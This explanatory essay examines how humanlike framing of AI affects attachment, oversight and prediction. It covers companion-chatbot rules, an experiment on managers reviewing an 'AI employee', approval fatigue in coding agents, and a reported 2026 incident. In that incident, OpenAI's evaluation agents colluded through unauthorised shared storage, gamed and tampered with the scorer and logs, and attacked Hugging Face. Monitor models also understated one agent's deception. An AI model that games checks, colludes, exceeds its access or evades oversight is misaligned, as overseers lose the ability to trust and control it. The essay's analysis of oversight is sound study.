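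A workplace agent is less likely to inspire such devotion, but the same conflict could arise on a small scale. Suppose the clerk at the garden machinery retailer has worked with the agent for a year and objects when the IT manager decides to withdraw it. The manager could ask which tasks will become harder without it. If the clerk says only this agent handles trade customers' discounts correctly, that should affect the decision. If the clerk mainly feels the agent deserves another chance, the manager can sympathize and still withdraw it.

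### Rules for companion AI in California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it wouldn't cover the retailer's agent. It also doesn't regulate how a company retires a companion chatbot.

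In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let users leave easily, which would rule out the manipulative messages some companion apps send when users say goodbye. The draft asks providers to take steps such as giving advance notice when they take a service offline.

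Both sets of rules mainly try to limit dependence while people are using a companion. If they succeed, they should also make it easier to withdraw one later. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that reminders will be enough, because its participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI and still became attached.

### A tester who became an advocate

Attachment can also affect the people whose job is to find a system's faults. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing LaMDA, one of the company's language models, for discriminatory or hateful speech. After long conversations with it, he concluded that it was sentient. After his managers rejected this claim, he went public. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

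Lemoine had openly decided to regard LaMDA as a person, so his behaviour wasn't a social reflex. That decision increased the conflict with his job. He argued that Google should ask for the model's consent before experimenting on it, which would let a system refuse the tests meant to uncover its faults. But a company has an obvious interest in denying that its product can suffer, and testers must be free to report unwelcome conclusions. Lemoine did report his, but his evidence was weak because a model trained on human writing can produce moving statements about its feelings whether or not it has any.

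*How to dehumanize AI chatbots* (Elgan, 2026) reports that in the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, 17% of US adults believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% were not sure. Someone who thinks an AI might be sentient has a moral reason to oppose its withdrawal, even if they aren't attached to it. In Wu's study, 12% of the posts that made a demand concerned rights and welfare, a category that covers the treatment of both users and AI.

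Talking to a humanlike AI can change people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, after a month, people who had talked to warm versions of an AI scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point measure of belief that AI is conscious than people who had talked to cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect. All the versions came from the same model and differed mainly in manner, so the warm ones gave people little evidence of consciousness.

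Testers may spend far longer with a system than these participants did. A company could limit the effect by rotating testers, or by having someone who has never talked to the system review the logs before anyone decides whether to keep the system. The reviewer should also see the tester's objections, because long experience with a system can reveal faults and strengths that are not obvious from the logs.

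## Checking the work of an agent presented as a colleague

Some companies give their AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. A manager might check such an agent's work less carefully than a tool's output, because colleagues are supposed to answer for their own mistakes. Or the manager might check it more carefully, as they would a new recruit's. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving managers identical documents to review but different accounts of who had written them.

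### One set of documents, three supposed authors

The researchers, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

About a week later, 857 of them came back for the experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. One randomly chosen group was told that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. A second group was told that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The analysis covers 813 people, because 44 failed an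 attention check.

Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. The manager caught 35% of the errors, and 70% of the flags are correct. F1 is twice the product of these shares divided by their sum, or 2 × 0.35 × 0.70 / 1.05 = 0.47. Someone who flags every line catches all the errors but gets a low score because most of the flags are wrong.

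Calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no detectable difference to the average score, which was about 0.48 in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −0.04 to 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely. The label had no significant average effect on requests for further review or on how much responsibility managers took, either. In the 1996 team experiment, a label alone also changed nothing.

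### Managers whose firms list agents on the chart

Calling the supposed author an AI employee instead of an AI tool changed the results of managers whose firms already list agents on an organization chart. The table shows the changes for these managers and for managers at other firms.

| Outcome | Level with the AI tool, firms that list agents | Change with the AI employee, same firms | Change with the AI employee, other firms |
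|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for a second reviewer, with a possible penalty | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

In relative terms, accuracy in the firms that list agents fell by about 16%, and requests for a second reviewer rose by 44%.

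In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained to HRD how responsibility shifts. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet normally blame themselves, Wiles said, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a manager whose firm had named its agent Kevin, and people there would ask why Kevin had made a mistake. These managers knew who was in charge, unlike outsiders, who may blame an agent because they can't see who runs it.

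The data only partly support the claim by Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, that the requests for a second reviewer amounted to "passing the buck" (Fortune, 2026). Nearly everyone asked for a second reviewer when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers added a version in which managers gained reward tickets for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. The average manager caught well under half, so asking was often the right decision. In firms that list agents, the AI-employee label made managers' decisions match their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Some of them may have realised how much they had missed, though a colleague would still have had to redo the work.

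Managers in these firms didn't treat ALEX-3 like a human subordinate either. Their accuracy didn't fall when they thought Alex had written the documents, and may even have been slightly higher than with the tool. If people simply applied their habits for human colleagues to machines, as the original CASA thesis suggests, managers would have scrutinized ALEX-3 and Alex similarly. The job title seems to have let managers hold ALEX-3 responsible without prompting them to supervise it as they would a person.

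Expecting an agent to answer for its work is debatable as an example of a social reflex. A firm that puts an agent on its organization chart has told its managers, more or less officially, that the agent has duties of its own. A manager who expects the agent to answer for its work may just be acting on what the firm said.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

Press accounts often give a figure other than 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* says the study found that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the author was an AI employee, and O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18%. Neither explains the calculation, but the figures most likely differ because they use different measures of accuracy. The 16% is the fall in F1. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative fall of about 19%, and the 18% is probably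 a slightly different calculation of that fall.

More seriously, both accounts present the result as if it applied to all the managers. BCG also mentions "more than 1,200 managers", the number surveyed, but the effect comes from less than a quarter of the 813 people in the analysis. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) is more careful and reports both the lack of an average effect and the subgroup result.

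The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 713 people with usable accuracy scores worked in firms that list agents, it contains about 160 people, or about 55 for each supposed author. The researchers also examined more than 20 outcomes, and about one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of firm is strongest for requests for a second reviewer (p ≈ 0.004), weaker for accuracy (p ≈ 0.03), and weakest for responsibility (p ≈ 0.06 to 0.08).

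Firms were not randomly assigned to put agents on their org charts. The firms that did so were larger, and the managers who responded for them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could produce the same pattern, and none did. But managers in these firms may have worked with agents that performed well, which would give them a sensible reason to check less. The managers' own impressions don't help much in explaining the pattern, since 66% of them said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% in other firms.

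Another difficulty is that managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on their team for six months. People reasonably check a new tool more than an established one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Alex group also read about a six-month team member, and their accuracy didn't fall.

*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's entry in a public trial registry, lists the planned outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned to split the managers in this way. The researchers did ask about the charts in the first survey, before anyone had heard of ALEX-3, so the experiment can't have influenced the answers. The paper dates the study to January 2025, but that year must be wrong,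 because the registry shows that the trial was registered on 6 January 2026 and the experiment was scheduled for 9 to 16 January.

The study gives good reason to suspect that an agent's job title can weaken checking of its work in firms that take the title seriously. A second study, designed around such firms, would be needed to establish this.

### Approval fatigue, automation bias and lost skill

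Even in the firms where the label mattered, it explains only a small part of the errors managers missed. Managers in the tool group missed about 59% of the errors, although nobody had described the AI as a colleague. Time pressure probably accounts for some of these missed errors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. Approval fatigue leads them to approve requests with little scrutiny, and automation bias makes them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, especially when they are overloaded. They also lose track of what the agent has done, and their skills fade because it does the work that used to give them practice. When something goes wrong, they are poorly prepared to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the better a system works, the less practice its operators get at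 handling failures.

Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the approvals of tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim. The agent could then become harder to oversee without anyone intending it.

The studies behind this argument vary in how closely they resemble overseeing an agent. Some found that people take fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about how people check deletions in a database. The paper also relies on programmers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise an agent. Little of this evidence comes from studies that followed overseers for months and measured how many faults they caught, so the claim that overseers lose skill over time is plausible but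 not yet well tested.

Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions suggests that skill matters when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those by apparent experts in the task ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those by apparent novices. A language model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts. If the clerk at the garden machinery retailer stops handling customer records, they may eventually lose the ability to spot a mother and daughter wrongly listed as duplicates.

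People can also check less even when they are not biased or tired. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who rationally weighs the effort of checking against its benefit to them. Small differences in how well workers can verify an output may lead to large differences in how much they check. If an employer loses more from an error than the worker does, it will get less checking than it wants, regardless of how it presents the agent.

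### How often users approve and interrupt agents

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August 2026 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, since most are for routine commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single actions, although people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

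Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why testers missed 83% of the commands near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, or not understood the command. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. The decline is less certain if the vendor didn't randomise when the dangerous command appeared, because people who approve quickly get through more requests and so would be more likely to see a late one. Anthropic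 also had an interest in the comparison, because it used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

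Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That interpretation is reasonable, and it lends some support to an objection Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. But users have little reason to interrupt an agent that waits for permission at every step, so interruptions would rise once they stopped approving each step, even if they became no more watchful. People who disliked the agent have also probably stopped using it, so the experienced users don't represent everyone who tried it.

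Users interrupt agents mostly for ordinary reasons. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. These figures don't show how often an interruption prevented harm. They also don't show whether anyone held back from interrupting out of politeness, because logs record only the interruptions that happened.

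In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Fewer approval requests should mean less fatigue, but users may also know less about what the agent has been doing when a request does arrive. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

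### How developers supervise coding agents

Overseers do more than approve requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the task, and continue when they check its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises the developers' methods as setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

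Developers also take shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues' account of the same research, developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Even experienced programmers rely too much on the agent when they work in a language they don't know well. These shortcuts save effort, and people could take them with any automated system.

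A request can also be hard to judge even after a careful reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that developers have to work out both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task they assigned. The retailer's clerk may understand "delete 40 records" and still not know whether those 40 were in the approved plan.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between checking the code an agent produces and checking the actions it takes. Earlier research mostly examined one or the other, so it couldn't show whether people who review code carefully also read permission requests carefully. In Wiles and colleagues' study, managers reviewed only finished documents. A job title might have a different effect when the overseer is approving actions and has seconds to decide while the agent waits.

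### An experiment to separate the causes

In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the AI employee had a name, a reporting line and a longer history with the team all at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Researchers could separate social causes from the others by varying the agent's name, role and workload independently.

Suppose researchers recruit people who approve an agent's changes to a customer database. Half see requests from "Alex", and half from "the record-matching program". Within each half, some read that the agent is a member of their team who is responsible for the database, and others read that it is software they are running themselves. Everybody gets the same requests, time limit, pay and information about the agent's past accuracy. The researchers plant one wrongful deletion, which each person sees after either five or 60 requests, chosen at random.

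If people respond socially to the agent, its name or role should affect how many of them catch the deletion, even when it comes early. If fatigue is the cause, people should miss the deletion more often after 60 requests, whatever the agent is called. The name might also matter only after 60 requests, which would suggest that tired people fall back on social habits. If the role changes whom people hold responsible but not how many errors they catch, the problem would be more with accountability than with noticing errors.

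The researchers could also record whether people opened the customer's file before approving. This would distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked and approved anyway, probably because they misjudged the case or deferred to the agent.

Such an experiment would need more people than the subgroup contained. The standard error of the average effect in Wiles and colleagues' study implies that F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 0.21. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 at the 5% level therefore requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21/0.07)² ≈ 141 people on each side of a comparison. If the new experiment also scored people on F1 across many requests, about 280 people in total would be enough to test the name, the role and the workload, since everyone counts in all three comparisons. Testing whether the workload changes the effect of the name by 0.07 would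 take about four times as many.

All participants should come from firms that already list agents on an organization chart, because the label had no detectable effect elsewhere. A large company could also add its agent to the chart in half of its departments, chosen at random. That would show whether the chart itself changes how people check the agent's work, which comparing existing firms cannot show.

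### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene. Automation bias means relying too much on a system's output, so the requirement to stay alert to it is relevant whether an overseer accepts a mistake out of habit or because the agent seems like a trusted colleague.

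Awareness may not be enough, however. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study was measuring, and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need training, enough time and clear responsibilities, which depend more on the employer than on the overseer's attitude.

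The requirement will not apply to any high-risk system until December 2027, so companies that use such systems have a year or more to test whether their overseers catch planted errors. They would learn more from this than from a signed statement that everyone has read about automation bias.

### A named owner, review standards and pauses

Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named human owner who answers for its work. This should help with the shift of responsibility they found, and earlier research on accountability suggests that people put more effort into a judgment when they expect somebody to evaluate it. But Wiles and colleagues didn't test the effect of naming an owner. Managers in the tool group, who took most of the responsibility, still missed more than half of the errors, so a clear sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee careful checking.

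An owner also needs the power to change the agent. At the retailer, the owner should be the IT manager, who controls the agent's permissions. If the clerk were the owner, they would take the blame for a matching rule they can't edit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. If the IT manager's bonus depends on how many duplicates the agent removes, somebody else should review the deletions.

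Minimum review standards are probably more useful for noticing faults, provided they specify what to check. The instruction "review carefully" gives a tired clerk nothing to do differently. A better rule would require the clerk to open 20 randomly chosen proposed deletions and compare each pair of customer files before approving the batch. If 10% of the deletions are wrong, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 82%, so the retailer would also need a backup.

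The retailer can test whether the standard works by planting known errors among the proposed deletions, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to look only for the planted errors. The retailer could reduce both problems by varying the errors and using the results to decide when people need a break or a different task, rather than to rank them. A second reviewer also helps, but only if the first still checks. In Wiles and colleagues' subgroup, managers asked for more help while catching fewer errors themselves.

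Deliberate pauses come in two forms. One interrupts the decision, for example by having the clerk estimate the number of duplicates before seeing the agent's list. If the clerk expects about 50 and the agent proposes 400, the difference is hard to overlook. The other gives people a rest or moves them to different work for a while. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports shorter sessions, but they caught so little even at the start that rest alone would leave most of the problem.

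If an agent paused before every action, people would also start clicking through the pauses without checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, and annoyed users may switch the pauses off. Companies should therefore reserve pauses for actions that are hard to undo. Based on Anthropic's figures, it may also be better to ask people to judge whole plans where possible, as long as software then checks that the agent follows them.

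The simplest change would be to stop calling the agent an employee. Companies would lose little by this, since the label did not make managers in the experiment more eager to adopt AI. But the experiment changed only what managers read about a document's author, not their firms' organization charts, so it can't show whether managers who have worked with "Kevin" for a year would check the agent's work more carefully after the company took the name off the chart.

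## Whether humanlike descriptions help people foresee misconduct

Taking an agent's name off the organisation chart could also make its misconduct harder to foresee. A manager who thinks of "Kevin" as somebody trying to get through a long list may foresee that Kevin will cut corners, while a manager who thinks of a record-matching program may expect only bugs. People have a lifetime of practice in predicting what someone will do from what that person wants. If that skill works on AI agents, it could help overseers notice misconduct early, or prevent it by narrowing an agent's permissions in advance.

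### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it works out what a system ought to believe, given the information it receives, and what goals it ought to have, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the laws of physics and with predicting from a thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Hardly anyone could work out a strong chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who knows the game can assume it is trying to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen.

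Taking the intentional stance doesn't require any belief about a system's inner life. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that people say Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has feelings. Unlike a social reflex, the stance is a deliberate choice, and people can drop it when another method predicts better.

Goedecke argues that treating AIs as humanlike predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. AI models learn from human writing, and companies then train them to have a personality, so Goedecke expects them to act like humans by default.

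This claim goes further than Dennett's. Assigning an agent a goal assumes very little else about it, whereas calling it humanlike also suggests that it has loyalties, gets embarrassed and fears death. Suppose the IT manager at the garden machinery retailer tells the agent to remove as many duplicates as possible. A clerk can predict that it will merge doubtful pairs just by assigning it that goal. If the clerk also imagines a person in its place, they may wrongly expect it to have learned from last week's mistake.

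### The break-in at Hugging Face

Goedecke's main evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 cybersecurity scenarios (Newport, 2026, *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*). In a typical task, an agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the agents' behaviour by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours, they had a method for working out the secret code in any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would penalise them for cheating,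 so they spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate, including by tampering with the scorer and the logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, so METR and Redwood did not assess the company's safeguards.

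The intentional stance explains these events well, as long as the observer keeps track of what the agents believed. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scorer only checked whether the code was right. An observer who predicted the agents' behaviour from this fact alone would have expected them to submit their codes on the first day and stop. But the agents' instructions had warned that they would fail if they got the code in any way other than the intended one. An observer who took this warning into account could have predicted that they would keep looking for a way past a check that did not exist.

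Knowing the agents' purpose also helps in choosing a remedy. If they had mainly been trying to get answers stored at Hugging Face, removing the answers might have ended the attack. Since they were mostly trying to learn about the scorer, letting them report a task as impossible might have helped more. Patel cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible.

### The dispute over Patel's account

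Patel, a podcaster, tells the story as the rise and fall of three secret "civilizations" of AI agents. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel compares the agent that started the second group's message board to Philip of Macedon, and its successor to Alexander the Great. Patel says that agents stuck on impossible tasks probably felt as if they had been banging their heads against a wall for a week, and that they became "giddy with excitement" when they found one another.

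Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the core of Seth's objection. Seth wrote that agents don't experience time, cannot die because they were never alive, and don't want or assume anything. They follow their code, he wrote, "just as water finds its way down a slope". He fears that humanlike language distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

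Seth's objection is strongest against Patel's claims about feelings, because excited text doesn't show that anything felt excitement. The transcripts do contain excited language, such as "OH MY GOD!", and the agents themselves called their group a "collective". One of the investigators wrote in the LessWrong discussion thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that excitement seemed common, but that they had not studied emotional language systematically. Patel's remark about how the week felt also doesn't improve a forecast, because readers can predict just as much from knowing that the agents had tried for a long time and failed.

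The objection is weaker against words such as "assumed". The agents' days of extra work make no sense without their assumption about the scorer. Comparing them to water on a slope doesn't help much, since nobody wrote code telling them to set up a message board. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described modern AI as "an alien mind" that is "grown more than designed", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). Such a mind could lack a human's other motives and still have goals that people can use to predict it.

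Seth bases his certainty that agents experience nothing on the argument, made in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Goedecke replies that nobody knows whether conscious machines are possible and that philosophy cannot rule them out. An overseer doesn't need to settle this question to predict an agent's behaviour.

*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) surveyed the replies for Nosian Magazine and found that people's positions did not simply follow their employers'. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher there, warns that too little anthropomorphism is also a risk, because people who think of these systems as tools imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. At OpenAI,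 Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, while a researcher known online as Roon thinks picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people better for the future. Hurley calls Anthropic's researchers a partial exception because they mostly seem to agree on humanlike language.

### An explanation from training

Some critics described the incident in purely technical terms. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes, wrote that OpenAI had let thousands of programs write to a shared directory and that the programs had written text files there. His description identifies a fault that OpenAI could fix, but it doesn't explain why the agents used the directory to organise an attack.

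Patel's essay gives a better technical explanation of the agents' cooperation. OpenAI had been training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. During that training, some agents had already begun exchanging messages through shared storage and had found a way from there to the internet. Both behaviours raised the agents' scores, so the training rewarded them. Someone who knew about this training could have predicted much of the cooperation without thinking of the agents as humanlike. This weakens Goedecke's claim that anyone who sees AIs as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each piece of cooperative behaviour.

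OpenAI was in the best position to make that prediction, but apparently nobody there made it in time. In early July, the agents sent so many messages that the shared storage crashed. The company repaired the flaw the agents had used to take control of the storage, and the repair also wiped their message board. According to Patel, the staff responsible for detecting incidents did not realise that the agents had been communicating. Knowledge of a system's training helps only if somebody asks what that training might lead to. Imagining what people would do in the same position may be a quick way to come up with that question, even if answering it requires knowledge of the training.

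### Where humanlike predictions succeeded and failed

The table compares what someone might expect of 1,200 people in the agents' position with what the agents did. Most of the findings come from Greenblatt's summary. The account of the refusal comes from a passage of the report that a reader quoted in the LessWrong thread, and the figures on warnings come from *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that draws on METR's data.

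| What people might do | What the agents did | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a way around an impossible task | Found a general cheat within hours | Yes |
| Pool their efforts and divide the work | Shared methods, and one agent organised much of the research | Yes |
| In a few cases, refuse to take part | At least one avoided the attack as "malicious activity" | Yes |
| Hide their cheating from their bosses | Tried to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people | Mostly not |
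| Warn somebody | Three considered it, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried | No |
| Put their own results before those of strangers | Some deliberately ended their runs to gather information for the group | Not in these cases |

Anyone can fill in the first column after the fact, so the table is only a rough test. Another person might have expected less loyalty to the bosses or more to the group.

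The most instructive failure is that no agent warned people. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of warning somebody, the chance that nobody would is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. But the agents were not independent, because one internal model produced nearly all of the activity. Whatever kept one agent from warning people probably affected most of the others too. Someone who pictures the agents as a crowd of people will expect a whistleblower, and may feel safer than they should.

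The same problem can arise when companies use AI models to check other models. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the incident, to read the transcripts. According to the LessWrong thread, one of these models did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description. A second model suggested that even this account might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either model had intentionally played down the deception. People often use colleagues' approval as an excuse, and a person who thinks of agents as a team might accept it from them too.

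Goedecke counts the agents' self-sacrifice as a success for the humanlike reading. But people rarely give up their own chances for strangers they met a few hours earlier. Many of the agents that had already seen a secret code thought of themselves as "poisoned" and expected to fail anyway, so they had less to lose by helping, though this doesn't explain why they helped. Ending a run is also not much like dying, so the word "sacrifice" may make the behaviour seem more human than it was.

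Goedecke says that the humanlike side predicted such behaviour as early as 2009 and links to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*. That essay is about whether rational people would fight to defend their society, not about language models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the findings "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than its author had considered possible. A reader in the LessWrong thread had expected ruthless and deceptive behaviour in general, but not that agents would recruit others whose budgets had nearly run out. People who read the agents as humanlike therefore seem to have predicted trouble better than they predicted its form.

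Goedecke's argument is also hard to disprove. A critic could reply that a stochastic parrot trained on human writing would naturally act like a human. Goedecke says that anyone who thinks so has already accepted the humanlike view. In that case, both sides make the same predictions, and the incident can't show which is right.

### Evidence on forecasts and blame

One earlier result suggests that knowing an AI's goal matters more than how human it seems. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, labeling a chatbot as an AI made no difference, but reading its instructions roughly halved its influence. However, the experiment measured resistance to persuasion, not whether people could predict what an AI would do.

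Researchers could test foresight directly with an incident that is not yet public. They would explain the set-up to everyone, but describe the agents to one group as software, to a second as systems with particular goals, and to a third as a team of colleagues. Participants would estimate the probability of various events, such as an agent warning a person. Researchers could grade these forecasts with the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy in which lower is better. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If no agent warned anyone, a forecast of 90% would score 0.81 and a forecast of 20% would score 0.04. Participants could also divide the blame between the agents and the company, which would show whether a description that improves forecasts also changes whom people blame.

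Many critics worry about that shift. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that humanlike terms in policy can make developers and institutions seem less in control. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, add that such language lets large technology companies steer the debate on regulation. Neither work measures these effects, and the experiments already described had mixed results. The AI-employee experiment found weak evidence that a job title led some managers to assign the AI more responsibility. But in the hiring studies by Bigman and colleagues, people blamed a company less when an algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had, so calling an agent a mere program may not direct blame to its owner either.

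Goedecke doesn't think humanlike language excuses companies, because OpenAI would still be to blame if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Salvaggio (2026) also blames OpenAI, citing its insufficient safeguards. But the comparison with interns has a weakness, because people usually blame interns as well as their employer, and courts can punish both. Someone who pictures the agents as interns may assign part of the blame to the agents, which can't be held accountable.

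The people who build and describe AI products don't agree on what "humanlike" means either. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 30 US technology workers, including engineers, product managers and communications staff, who had several, sometimes competing, ideas of humanlikeness. They could describe a wide range of risks to individuals, their professions and society, but they had little guidance and relied on partial knowledge from their own jobs.

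The groups met in October and November 2023 and talked mostly about chatbots, and only four participants worked on training models. Their views therefore don't show how well people predict agents today. Díaz and colleagues recommend that developers define "humanlike" more precisely. The same advice would have helped in the dispute over Patel's essay, where some people defended the claim that agents pursue goals while others attacked the claim that agents have feelings.

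### Describing goals and naming owners

An incident report can and should explain an agent's conduct by its goals while still making clear who is responsible. Engineers can use a sentence like "The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked" to predict what similar agents might do next. A court or regulator also needs a sentence like "OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and let them write to shared storage" to know whose decisions to examine.

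According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. Since companies control training and deployment, explaining those motives would involve examining the companies' choices.

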